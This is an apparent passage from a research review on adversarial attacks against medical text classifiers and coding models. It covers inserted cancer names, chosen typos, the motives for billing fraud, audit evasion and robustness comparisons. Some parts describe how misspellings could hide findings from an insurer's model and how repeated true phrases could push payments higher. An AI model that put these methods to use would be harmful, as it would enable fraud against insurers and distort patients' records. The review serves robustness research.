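Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad compared misspellings with a cruder method, adding words. They used 6,360 pathology reports from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and the task was to assign each report to one of 25 cancer types. They trained a convolutional network with max pooling, like the one Raja and Tuwani attacked but with filters that cover three, four or five words, and tested it on 1,272 reports.

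The attacker in this experiment never queries the network, but guesses that it relies on the names of the cancer types. The attacker then misspells those names, adds them or swaps one for another. The experiment focused on three names: "breast" (one of the largest classes), "sarcoma" (a medium-sized one) and "leukemia/lymphoma" (one of the smallest).

| Change to every test report | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
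|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9623 | 0.9400 |
| Letters scrambled or deleted in the three names | 0.9230 | 0.8815 |
| "breast" added once at the end | 0.8003 | 0.8156 |
| "breast" added three times at the end | 0.2335 | 0.2029 |
| "breast" added five times at the end | 0.1486 | 0.0915 |
| "breast" added 20 times at the end | 0.1486 | 0.0915 |
| "breast" added three times at random places | 0.7193 | 0.7501 |
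| "sarcoma" added three times at the end | 0.7594 | 0.6818 |
| "lymphoma" added three times at the end | 0.7932 | 0.7367 |
| All 25 names replaced with "breast" | 0.3774 | 0.4209 |

All four kinds of misspelling, from a single deleted letter to a full shuffle, gave the same scores to four decimal places. Since each report has one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so a score of 0.9230 means that the network classified 1,174 of the 1,272 reports correctly, 50 fewer than before the attack. Fatehi and colleagues explain that the network treats every altered name as an unknown word, so it makes no difference how the letters changed.

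The 50 reports also show how much the network depended on the names. Before the attack, it had assigned 171 test reports to the three cancers. Even if all the new errors were among those, the network still classified roughly 70 percent of them correctly with the name misspelled throughout, so other words in the reports must have been enough. Performance fell more on the smaller classes, which is why macro-F1 fell further than micro-F1.

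Added words did far more damage because they supply false evidence instead of removing true evidence. Fatehi and colleagues observed that placing the copies side by side matters. This is because three copies in a row fill a three-word filter and five fill the widest filter, while copies at random places rarely share a filter and have a weaker effect. Max pooling ignores further repetition of the same pattern, so 20 copies gave the same score as five.

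In the pathology reports, "breast" was the most damaging of the three words, and the frequent class was the easiest to make the network predict by mistake. Fatehi and colleagues attribute this to the network's bias toward large classes. Raja and Tuwani had expected the opposite and left rare codes out of their experiment because they considered them too easy to attack.

The results may not carry over fully to medical coding. The cancer network must choose one label, so a strong signal for breast cancer replaces the correct label. A coding model scores each code separately, so inserting a phrase would probably add a code without changing most of the others, which someone seeking a higher payment would prefer.

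### Removing the names

As a defense, Fatehi and colleagues removed all 25 class names from the reports and trained a new network on the remaining text. Its micro-F1 on unattacked reports was 0.9544, 0.0079 below the original network's. Adding three copies of "breast", "sarcoma" or "lymphoma" did not change that score, and after the misspelling and replacement attacks it was 0.9583.

The design of the test almost guarantees this success. The attacks used only words from the list that had been removed, and a network that has never learned anything about the word "breast" can't be misled by it. An attacker who added "mastectomy" or "ductal" instead might still succeed, but Fatehi and colleagues did not try words outside the list. Removing those words too would protect the network against them, but each removal would leave it with less evidence for classifying the text.

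Removing terms did little harm here because a pathology report describes a tumor in many ways besides naming its site. A discharge summary, however, may mention a secondary diagnosis only once, by name. Removing "hypertension" and "pneumonia" from such notes would take away the best evidence for those codes, and a system that covers thousands of codes would have to remove thousands of terms. The method therefore suits tasks with few labels and a lot of redundant text, but not automatic coding of the full ICD list.

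### The motive

The motive usually given for such attacks is money. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues made this case for American healthcare in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and a 2019 article in *Science* brought it to a wider audience. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Some hospitals and doctors "upcode", choosing the codes that pay most, and insurers spend millions of dollars on staff and software to catch them. Finlayson and colleagues expected that insurers would eventually require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could secretly influence that algorithm could then move large sums.

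Insurers could have a motive too. In one scenario, an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms a diagnosis, so it alters the images of mild cases to make fewer patients qualify. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on payment rules.

Their experiments support only part of this argument. They attacked three image classifiers, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. With access to the model, they reduced accuracy to zero. Without it, they prepared the altered images on a substitute model of the same design, and accuracy still fell to between 0.01 and 37.9 percent. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without access to the model, but unlike typos, which are always visible, tiny changes to every pixel of an image can be impossible to see. Finlayson and colleagues extended their conclusions to medical text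 and billing codes by analogy.

Motive also depends on who owns the model. A hospital that runs its own coding software has little reason to deceive it, because its coders can enter a different code. Deception is profitable when the model belongs to someone else and controls payment, as in the scenario of an insurer's algorithm that checks claims. Within a hospital, the more plausible motive is to make a false code look like the output of neutral software.

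### Who can change a note, and who can test the model

Whoever writes a note can misspell anything in it, and so can anyone who handles the text before the doctor signs it, such as a transcriptionist or a dictation company. Wang and colleagues consider summaries especially exposed because outside dictation systems often produce them. Companies that provide AI scribes now have similar access. Coders and insurers can usually read notes but not change them, so an insurer that wanted to remove codes would have difficulty planting typos.

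The attacks also require different kinds of access to the model:

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Typos chosen by gradient (Raja and Tuwani) | The model's internals, the correct codes and many trial runs |
| Synonyms and typos chosen by score (Mondal) | The probability of each answer, for many altered versions of the text |
| Added cancer names (Fatehi and colleagues) | The names of the possible labels |

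Doctors don't have the access to a coding system's internals that its developer has. *MedAttacker* (2021) attacks models that predict risks from structured patient records. Because commercial health models often run as closed online services, it uses only the model's scores. On a dementia dataset it did better than an attack with full access, so lack of access to the internals is a weaker obstacle than it seems.

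The number of trial runs is a more serious obstacle. Mondal's method deletes one word at a time, so a 1,400-word summary would need 1,400 runs before the first edit. A hospital employee might be able to do this with the hospital's own software, if it displays scores. A doctor who faces an insurer's model sees only whether the insurer pays each claim, often after a delay. The doctor could still learn over many claims which phrases work, but could hardly search for typos one letter at a time. The doctor could also practice on a substitute model trained on MIMIC-III, though none of these experiments tested whether typos chosen on one coding model also fool another.

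Adding words needs no such preparation. The ICD code titles are public, and anyone can guess that a coding model responds to them.

### What an audit would find

An auditor compares the codes on a claim with the patient's record. If typos make the software add a code for a condition the patient doesn't have, the record still contains no evidence of that condition, and the auditor can reject the code without noticing the typos. Fooling the software therefore helps an attacker only if no person checks the result, or if people check so few claims that the attacker can accept the loss.

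A missing code is less likely to attract attention. Auditors who look for overpayments have little reason to search a note for conditions that the hospital failed to bill, and a misspelled "pneumonia" looks like an ordinary typo. Billing errors are also common without any attack. Raja and Tuwani cite an estimate that preventable ones cost Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, $31.6 billion in the 2018 fiscal year. An auditor can't tell from one unsupported code whether it came from an attack, a weak model or a tired coder.

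A pattern of typos would be more revealing, because natural errors fall on all sorts of words, while an attacker's would be concentrated in the terms that decide the codes. Changing a finished note could also leave an entry in the record system's log under the editor's name, but a doctor who planted the typos while writing the note would avoid this.

### Typos compared with added words

Upcoding requires a particular code to appear, and typos are poorly suited to this because they mainly remove evidence. An attacker could try to produce the code by, for example, turning one acronym into another, but that is much harder than causing an arbitrary error.

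Typos are better suited to hiding information. A hospital might want software to overlook a complication that counts against its quality record. A doctor might misspell a finding that contradicts a profitable diagnosis, hoping an insurer's model would miss it. Spammers have long misspelled forbidden words in a similar way to get them past email filters. Finlayson and colleagues mention this as an early form of adversarial example, along with "good word attacks", in which spammers add harmless words to make a message look legitimate.

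Adding words is a more direct way to raise a payment than introducing typos, but a false statement in a medical record is evidence of fraud, while a typo is easy to excuse. The word "breast" written three times at the end of a lung cancer report would also puzzle any reader. Finlayson and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which every word is true but the combination brings an unusually high payment. A doctor could mention a minor but real condition several times, in phrases known to push the model toward a higher payment. A spell checker would find nothing wrong, and an auditor could object only to the emphasis. Such additions avoid the main risks of both typos and false statements, but Fatehi and colleagues did not test them, so it is unclear how well they would work.

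### Experiments and real cases

Raja and Tuwani, Araujo, Mondal, Fatehi and their colleagues all ran their typo attacks on research datasets, against models they had trained or adapted themselves. None of them attacked a coding system in use. Finlayson and colleagues present their scenarios as hypothetical, and the fraud they document didn't involve deceiving a model. In one example, a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

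The current dispute between American insurers and hospitals over AI coding tools also concerns something simpler than a character-level attack. These tools can find and bill more diagnoses, as their buyers intended, without anyone changing the spelling in a note.

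## Clinical text and standard English compared

Two August 2021 studies from one research group at the Medical University of Vienna come closest to testing Raja and Tuwani's comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) adds small errors to ordinary English, and *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) adds nearly the same errors to medical text. With one typo per text, the medical models lost less accuracy than the general ones, the opposite of what we would expect if Raja and Tuwani were right. But the studies also used different models, tasks and datasets, and some of those differences could produce the gap on their own.

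### Random typos in both kinds of text

Both studies used random noise. A program inserted, deleted, swapped, replaced or doubled a letter in a randomly chosen word. In other runs, it changed the word's case or replaced the word with a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. The models had been trained on the original texts, so these errors appeared only in the test.

The general study tested three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and ELMo, an older network that builds each word's vector from its letters. The clinical study tested versions of BERT, XLNet and ELMo pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost with at most one edit per text, averaged over the seven kinds of error.

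| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary English** | | | |
| Film reviews, sorting by opinion | 17.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Questions, sorting by type | 15.8 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Question answering | 12.2 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| News, entity recognition | 12.2 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.8 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| **Medical text, clinical versions of the models** | | | |
| Sentence similarity | 8.1 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
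| Inference between sentences | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Trial abstracts, entity recognition | 6.1 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Relations between medical terms | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Losses here are percentages of the score on unedited text. For each type of network, the largest loss on medical text was smaller than the smallest loss on ordinary English. However, the two studies share only two tasks, entity recognition and sentence similarity, and on those the gap shrinks as the number of edits grows.

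| Task and model | Clean score | One edit | Relative | Four edits | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity recognition** | | | | | |
| BERT | 92.6 | −12.2 | 13.2% | −16.9 | 18.3% |
| ClinicalBERT | 73.6 | −6.1 | 8.3% | −12.0 | 16.3% |
| XLNet | 92.7 | −12.2 | 13.2% | −15.0 | 16.2% |
| ClinicalXLNet | 77.7 | −7.3 | 9.4% | −12.2 | 15.7% |
| ELMo | 90.2 | −10.2 | 11.3% | −13.8 | 15.3% |
| ClinicalELMo | 69.4 | −5.1 | 7.3% | −10.6 | 15.3% |
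| **Sentence similarity** | | | | | |
| BERT | 82.5 | −9.8 | 11.9% | −13.6 | 16.5% |
| ClinicalBERT | 83.7 | −8.1 | 9.7% | −13.1 | 15.6% |
| XLNet | 83.3 | −10.5 | 12.6% | −14.1 | 16.9% |
| ClinicalXLNet | 85.9 | −8.9 | 10.3% | −12.9 | 15.0% |
| ELMo | 80.7 | −9.2 | 11.4% | −13.2 | 16.4% |
| ClinicalELMo | 77.4 | −6.1 | 7.9% | −10.6 | 13.7% |

The clinical models' advantage comes entirely from the first edit. Between one edit and four, every clinical model in this table lost more additional points than its general counterpart. On entity recognition, for example, ClinicalBERT lost another 5.9 points and BERT another 4.7. This may be because the first edit had already caused most of the errors that were easy to cause in English text. A study that tested only four edits would have found the two kinds of text about equally vulnerable.

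Part of the gap also comes from Wikipedia's list of misspellings, which contains everyday words. Misspellings from the list lowered BERT's score by 21.3 points on news but ClinicalBERT's by only 6.7 on trial abstracts. Averaged over just the five keyboard slips, the losses are 10.6 points for BERT and 5.9 for ClinicalBERT on entity recognition, and 9.3 and 7.8 on sentence similarity. ClinicalBERT still loses less, but on similarity the difference is only about 1.5 points.

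### Why the gap may not come from the text

Entity recognition shows the largest gap but is the least fair comparison. The general models labeled people, organizations and places in Reuters news stories, while the "clinical" models labeled descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes in abstracts of clinical trials. Researchers write and edit those abstracts for publication, so this result doesn't show whether notes that doctors write in a hurry are more exposed.

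ClinicalBERT also had a lower clean score than BERT on that task (73.6 against 92.6), so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Relative losses only partly correct for this, because the answers a weaker model gets right may be the easy ones, which a typo is less likely to change.

The models also differ in size. Moradi and Samwald used the large version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while ClinicalBERT has about 110 million. It is unclear in which direction this difference affects the result. Several studies, including *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, conclude that size, training data, architecture and task all affect how well a model handles typos.

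Neither study reports the average length of its texts, so the share of words changed by "one edit" could differ. One edit changes a seventh of the words in "How many hearts does an octopus have?", one of the English questions, and an eleventh of the words in a clinical example about a patient's hepatoma. One typo in a whole trial abstract could hardly explain a model's 6-point drop, so Moradi and colleagues presumably cut the abstracts into sentences, but they don't describe this step.

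Sentence similarity is the better comparison. In both studies, the model rated how close two sentences were in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, and its score was the correlation with human ratings. Scores on clean text were almost equal. The clinical sentences were real clinical writing from the Mayo Clinic's records, while the English ones came from image captions, headlines and user forums. But the general models had 5,749 training pairs and the clinical ones only 1,442. The clinical test set had 412 pairs, so the sampling error on a correlation of 0.76 is about 2 points. The error on a drop in correlation is smaller, since the clean and misspelled versions use the same pairs, but a gap of 1.7 points could still be partly chance.

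Results can vary more between laboratories than between these two kinds of text. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT on the Stanford collection of film reviews, where one typo in a random word lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points. In the Vienna study, the five keyboard slips lowered BERT's accuracy on reviews from the same collection by an average of 15.3 points. The drop should have been smaller in the Vienna study, because Sun's program tried several typos of the random word and kept the most harmful. The teams used different sizes of BERT and describe different versions of the task, one with two grades of opinion and the other with five, but accuracy without typos was similar, at 92.9% and 92.2%. The 8.5-point difference between the two drops is unexplained, and it is five times the gap between BERT and ClinicalBERT on sentence similarity.

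Comparing letter errors with word changes within each study avoids some of these problems. Both teams also changed whole words, for example by deleting one or changing a verb's tense. If clinical text made models especially sensitive to spelling, letter errors should have done more harm relative to word changes in the clinical study than in the English one. On entity recognition, letter errors lowered BERT's score more than word changes did (12.2 points against 10.8), but they lowered ClinicalBERT's score less (6.1 against 7.3). On sentence similarity, the two kinds of change did about equal harm in both studies. The studies didn't use identical sets of word changes, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the claim that clinical notes are more exposed either.

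### Acronyms

Raja and Tuwani blamed acronyms as well as typos, and Moradi and colleagues tested acronyms separately in the clinical study. When they replaced phrases with standard medical abbreviations, such as "SOB" for "shortness of breath", ClinicalBERT lost 5.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the task. On each task, this was slightly more than its average loss from letter errors. Writing abbreviations out in full also lowered its scores, by 4.3 to 6.1 points.

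ClinicalBERT was pretrained on two million hospital notes but still handled a phrase and its abbreviation differently. This fits the view that abbreviations make clinical text harder to process. It doesn't show that they make character-level attacks more effective, because the program never misspelled the abbreviations it inserted. The general study didn't test replacing phrases with abbreviations, so we can't compare the losses with those in ordinary English.

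### Networks that read letters

ELMo lost the fewest points on every task in both studies, with one edit and with four. Both teams attribute this to its use of letters, which lets it recognize a misspelled word from the parts that are still intact. It scored lower than the other models on clean text, but higher than them on some tasks after the edits. In classifying English questions, for example, it averaged 76.0 after one edit, compared with 74.6 for BERT.

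Other experiments support the same conclusion. *CharBERT* (2020) adds character-level information to BERT. On deliberately misspelled English, BERT's performance fell by more than 30 percent, and CharBERT's fell by less. El Boukkouri and colleagues compared their character-based model with BERT on MedNLI, a dataset of clinical sentence pairs. The two models were less than a point apart on clean text, but the character-based model was about 5 points ahead when 40 percent of the test words were misspelled.

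The choice of network therefore affects how much damage random typos do in both kinds of text. On the English questions, ELMo lost 7 points less than BERT, a far larger difference than the one between clinical and ordinary sentences on the similarity task. ELMo's advantage may not extend to deliberately chosen typos, because a character-based model lost the largest share of its accuracy to them in the film-review experiment by Pruthi and colleagues.

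### Chosen typos in notes and in journal abstracts

The Vienna group also tested chosen typos, though only on medical text, in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021). The four character-level attacks were HotFlip, DeepWordBug and two versions of TextBugger, one with access to the model's internals and one without. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which letter changes will raise the model's loss the most, then searches for an effective combination.

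These attacks were tested on four transformers across five tasks, two using clinical sentences and three using abstracts of medical research. Clinical notes and abstracts share much of their vocabulary, but abstracts are edited. If hurried writing made models vulnerable, the attacks should have reduced performance more on the clinical tasks.

The table shows the average loss over the four attacks. BioBERT and Bio-ClinicalBERT have separate columns because their only difference is Bio-ClinicalBERT's further pretraining on two million MIMIC-III notes.

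| Task | Text | Loss, all four models | Relative loss | BioBERT | Bio-ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MedNLI) | Clinical | 18.9 | 22% | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| Similarity (MedSTS) | Clinical | 19.8 | 23% | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| Question answering | Abstracts | 20.1 | 24% | 18.9 | 21.8 |
| Relation classification | Abstracts | 21.0 | 23% | 21.7 | 19.7 |
| Sentence classification | Abstracts | 25.2 | 27% | 25.2 | 25.8 |

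The clinical tasks had the two smallest losses. The differences are slight except for sentence classification, and the type of task probably explains much of them. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simple tasks such as sentence classification are easier to attack than complex ones such as inference. They don't report how many letters each attack changed, so an attack may have made more edits to some texts than to others.

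Comparing Bio-ClinicalBERT with BioBERT is more informative because they have the same architecture and were tested on the same sentences with the same attacks. On both clinical tasks, Bio-ClinicalBERT had the best scores after every attack, with one tie. Its scores also fell 2.6 points less than BioBERT's on inference and 0.6 points less on similarity. On the abstracts, its scores fell less than BioBERT's on one task and more on two.

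Pretraining on hospital notes, which contain many typos and acronyms, therefore seems to have made the model slightly more robust on clinical text, contrary to the idea that noisy training text leaves a model fragile. The typos themselves may have helped, or the model may have learned clinical vocabulary and phrasing well enough to make better use of the words the attacker left unchanged. *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* found no clear benefit from the same kind of pretraining, but it tested the models on research articles and other biomedical sentences. The benefit may be limited to text that resembles the notes.

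### Film reviews beside discharge summaries

Raja and Tuwani took their method of choosing words by gradient from Sun and colleagues, but the two experiments have little else in common, so their results are hard to compare. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one typo in a high-gradient word cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9 to 69.0 percent. In Raja and Tuwani's, thirty such typos cut the coding network's top-5 precision from 0.62 to 0.377.

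| | Film reviews | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT, word pieces | CNN, whole words |
| Typical length | about 20 words | about 1,400 words |
| Possible labels | 2 | 50 |
| Correct labels per text | 1 | 5.7 on average |
| Measure | Accuracy | Top-5 precision |
| Which typo the program keeps | The one that raises the loss most | The one that lowers top-5 precision most |
| When the program stops | When the answer changes or the budget runs out | When the budget runs out |

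Which text seems more vulnerable depends on how we adjust for these differences. The next table compares the same two results using four reasonable measures. We assume a review is 20 words long.

| Yardstick | Reviews, 1 typo | Summaries, 30 typos | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss relative to clean score | 26% | 39% | Summaries |
| The same loss per typo | 26% | 1.3% | Reviews |
| The same loss per 1% of words edited | 5% | 18% | Summaries |
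| Loss relative to the lead over random guessing | 56% | 48% | Reviews |

The last row adjusts for random guessing, which is right half the time when there are two labels. Five codes picked at random from 50 would have an average precision of 5.7/50, or 0.11. The coding network therefore lost 0.243 of its 0.506 lead over chance, and BERT lost 23.9 points of its 42.9-point lead. None of these ways of expressing the loss is clearly the right one, so the difference between the two models' figures would not measure the effect of clinical text.

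Results differ just as much between tasks within standard English. Sun and colleagues also attacked BERT on SQuAD, a test in which the model answers questions about a passage of text. One typo in the question's most important word lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.2 to 45.9, a relative loss of 48 percent. That is nearly twice the loss on film reviews, with the same kind of model and attack. A similar gap between clinical text and standard English could therefore come from the difference in task rather than from the clinical writing.

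The type of network also matters. Sun's team fed the typos chosen for BERT to a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and, in this case, had a word vocabulary like the coding network's. One typo lowered its accuracy from 85.4 to 79.0 percent, and five lowered it to 75.8. In the same test, BERT's accuracy fell to 70.3 percent with one typo and 53.6 with five. The recurrent network lost less accuracy because the program had chosen the typos to fool BERT. Still, some of them also fooled the recurrent network, which the attacker had never queried.

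A second typo did less damage to BERT than the first, and from the seventh on, typos in high-gradient words did no further damage. Accuracy stayed at 53.0 percent because the program kept changing words it had already misspelled. Random typos, which continued to reach new words, did more harm from that point and lowered accuracy to 39.3 percent after ten. Raja and Tuwani avoided this problem by choosing a new word each time. The two attacks therefore differ most when many typos are allowed, which is another reason not to compare their curves.

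Sun's team also checked whether people noticed the typos, which bears on the idea that an attack is easier to hide in messy clinical notes. Ten people had three seconds to look for typos in each of 100 film-review sentences. With five random words misspelled, they noticed a typo in an average of 46 sentences. When the typos were in the words with the largest gradients, the average fell to 19. Typos placed this way can therefore escape a quick reader even in clean, ordinary English, though a clinical coder would have more than three seconds.

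### Later comparisons

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) tested seven "decision models" on ordinary and medical text with the same kind of typos. Decision models are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In two of the test sets, e-SNLI and HANS, the models decide whether one English sentence follows from another. In the medical set, they decide how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Each set has 300 examples.

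With typos in 20 percent of the content words, accuracy fell by 12 and 16 points on the two English sets, while at most 3 percent of the answers changed on the medical set. This comparison avoids the differences between models that weaken the Vienna comparison, and its result again goes against Raja and Tuwani's claim.

But Delaunay made the medical texts by combining neutral filler with planted signs of illness, such as "BP 68/40 mmHg", instead of using real notes. The program misspelled only words of at least three letters, so it would have left the numbers in a reading like this unchanged. The task was also easy for most of the models. Four of the seven sorted at least 97 percent of the clean medical texts correctly, while none did that well on either English set. A model with very high confidence in an answer can lose some of the evidence for it and still give the same answer.

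Two other studies compare general models with medical ones, though they reworded the text instead of misspelling it. In *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*, Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024) rephrased the official descriptions of ICD-10-CM codes and tested whether models could match each new version to the original. General models did better than clinical ones, and the researchers concluded that the clinical models are more sensitive to small changes in the input. Of the later studies, this one supports Raja and Tuwani most directly. However, the clinical models might also have done worse because they are poorer at matching short texts in general.

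Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared 16 general and medical language models from the same families and of similar sizes. They reworded 200 medical questions and kept only the versions that preserved the meaning. Some medical models were among the most stable and others were not, so medical training had no consistent effect. Both studies tested their models only on medical text, so they can show whether medical training makes a model fragile but not whether medical text is harder to protect.

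Some indirect evidence could also favor the claim. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos did less harm in English than in most of the other languages tested, across three families of models. The researchers attribute this to the amount of training data and to familiar scripts. Hospital notes are private and therefore rare in general training data, so a general model might cope worse with typos in them. This argument does not depend on the notes being messy. It would not apply, though, to a coding model trained on notes, which is the kind Raja and Tuwani attacked.

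### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would use one attack on the same networks, trained on a clinical collection and an English collection. The clinical collection could be the discharge summaries from the original experiment, and the English collection should match it in document length, number of labels and training size. Long newspaper or encyclopedia articles would represent edited English, and long forum posts would represent unedited English. The researchers would also have to choose labels that the networks predict about equally well before the attack, or repeat the test with several training set sizes.

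The networks should include the original word-based CNN, a transformer that uses word pieces, and one that reads characters. They should start from random weights in at least one version of the test, because pretraining on general English would favor the English documents.

The attacker's budget should be a share of the words, such as 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, with an equal number of random typos as a baseline. Top-5 precision changes in coarse steps, so the program should choose typos by their effect on the loss, and the researchers should report F1 as well. They should also count how often each document mentions the terms that support a label. A discharge summary may mention a diagnosis twice while a news article mentions its subject 20 times. The same budget would then remove a much larger share of the evidence from the summary.

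Natural errors need separate control because Raja and Tuwani proposed them as the cause. The researchers could prepare four versions of the clinical notes: as written, with typos corrected, with abbreviations written out, and with both changes. They could do the reverse with the English documents, adding typos, abbreviations or both at the rates they find in the notes. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) provides a collection of more than 40,000 realistic typos from Wikipedia's edit history. The collection contains few misspelled names, and medical terms would need their own list, such as the misspellings that Fivez and colleagues found in MIMIC-III.

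The researchers should train each network separately on each version. They should also test some networks on a version not used to train them, as El Boukkouri and colleagues did. This would separate the harm natural errors do to a document from the tolerance a network gains by training on them.

With one English collection, the design requires 48 attack runs: two collections, four versions, three networks and two ways of choosing words. At the 8 to 16 hours that a run took in 2020, they would take 16 to 32 days on a single graphics processor. Transformers would take longer than the CNN, but current processors are much faster, so computing time is no longer a serious obstacle.

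About 1,700 test documents in each collection would probably be enough. If the fall in top-5 precision varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between collections is

0.3 × √(2/1,700) ≈ 0.01.

The experiment could then detect a gap of about 0.02 if the researchers repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary between runs.

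The table gives four possible outcomes, with invented figures for the relative loss when the attacker edits 2 percent of the words.

| Notes as written | Notes corrected | English as written | English with errors added | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 40% | Notes are more vulnerable because of their typos and abbreviations |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 25% | Notes are more vulnerable for another reason |
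| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | The two kinds of text are equally vulnerable |
| 25% | 35% | 35% | 25% | Notes are less vulnerable because networks learn from their errors |

Only the result in the first row would confirm Raja and Tuwani's full claim. If the result matched the second row, they would be right that clinical models are more susceptible but wrong about the cause, and correcting the notes would not help. The likely causes would be the small number of words that support each code and the lack of substitutes for medical terms. In the first and last rows, comparing the versions with only typos or only abbreviations corrected would show which of those two features matters.

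## Large language models and other recent systems on misspelled medical text

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, random typos reduced large language models' performance on medical text only slightly. Average losses ranged from almost nothing on long hospital notes to about 7 percent on short case descriptions. But nobody seems to have published an attack that uses deliberately chosen misspellings against a language model that assigns ICD codes. The tests also used old models. The newest one that researchers identify by version came out in April 2025.

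### Typos, sound-alike words and missing words

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared typos with sound-alike words (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words. They tested typos and deletions at 10, 30 and 50 percent, and sound-alike words at 10, 20 and 30 percent. The typos were severe because the program changed 20 to 50 percent of the letters in each selected word.

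The article identifies two of the three models only as GPT and Llama. The third, BlueBERT, is a much smaller BERT-type model pretrained on medical text, and was tested only on the two classification tasks. Only one of the three tasks used clinical notes, and those notes were synthetic.

| Task | Text | Results | Stable or improved | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by sentiment | Tweets | 108 | 43 (40%) | 12 |
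| Identifying the type of disease | Research abstracts | 108 | 71 (66%) | 3 |
| Answering questions | Synthetic clinical notes | 54 | 37 (69%) | 0 |
| **All tasks** | | **270** | **151 (55.9%)** | **15 (5.6%)** |

A "stable" result is a loss of less than 5 percent of the original score, and a "collapse" is a loss of more than half. Of the 151 stable or improved results, 38 were improvements. The table omits the remaining 104 results, which were losses of between 5 and 50 percent.

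The 270 results come from only 72 separate combinations of model, task, error and level. Joshi and colleagues scored each classification run in four ways and each question-answering run in three, and counted every score. They also give a count with one score per combination, which separates the kinds of error:

| Error | Improved | Stable | Dropped | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
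| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

In this count, the four collapses behind the 5.6 percent collapse rate all came from deleted words. With typos, the score stayed stable or improved in 15 of 24 combinations. This difference suggests that these models recover some information from the letters of a misspelled word. The word-based network that Raja and Tuwani attacked could not do this, because it replaced almost every misspelling with the unknown token.

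The models were least stable on tweets and never collapsed on clinical notes, which doesn't fit the idea that clinical text is more exposed. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the typos may not have been in the notes. In the example Joshi and colleagues print, the typos are in the question about the note ("affec", "dicsharge"). The task is scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer that wrongly adds "no" to a finding could still score well.

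Some errors made a model's output more accurate. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the language model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumor). When errors affected terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label. In the attack on discharge summaries, misspelling "tube" and "feeds" also removed a wrong code. Joshi and colleagues found that errors lowered performance when they affected the medical terms that decided the answer, but usually changed nothing when they affected less important words.

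### Random errors in hospital notes

The test closest to medical coding comes from Koo's *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (2025). Koo gave Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini real discharge summaries of 8,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and had them predict the diagnoses at each patient's next visit. Koo damaged the notes in four ways, including character errors like those scanning software makes, such as "h1story" for "history".

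The table shows recall, the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that appeared among the model's ten predictions.

| Change to the notes | Rate | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| Scanning errors | 5–15% | 0.481 | 0.362 |
| Sound-alike words | 5–15% | 0.480 | 0.364 |
| Laboratory values removed | 20–30% | 0.478 | 0.363 |
| Earlier note repeated | 30–40% | 0.480 | 0.361 |

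No change moved recall by more than 0.003, which is strong evidence that random character errors do little harm on this task. But the models saw summaries from up to five visits, and long-term conditions such as high blood pressure tend to appear in all of them, so a misspelled mention is easier to make up for. A coding model may have to find a diagnosis that the doctor mentioned only once, where a misspelling could do more harm.

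The labels were also broad: Koo merged the diagnoses into 46 groups, whereas the full ICD-9 code set in MIMIC-III has almost 9,000 codes. Without this merging, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 0.109 on the original notes to 0.096 on notes with scanning errors, a relative loss of 12 percent. This is a single comparison at very low recall, but it suggests that typos may do more harm when a model has to choose among finer categories.

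Koo also reports that performance varied more for racial minorities and for patients aged 18 to 40 when the notes contained errors. The average harm to these groups may still be small. With scanning errors, GPT-4o-mini's recall rose from 0.4235 to 0.4238 for the younger patients and from 0.364 to 0.367 for patients of unknown race.

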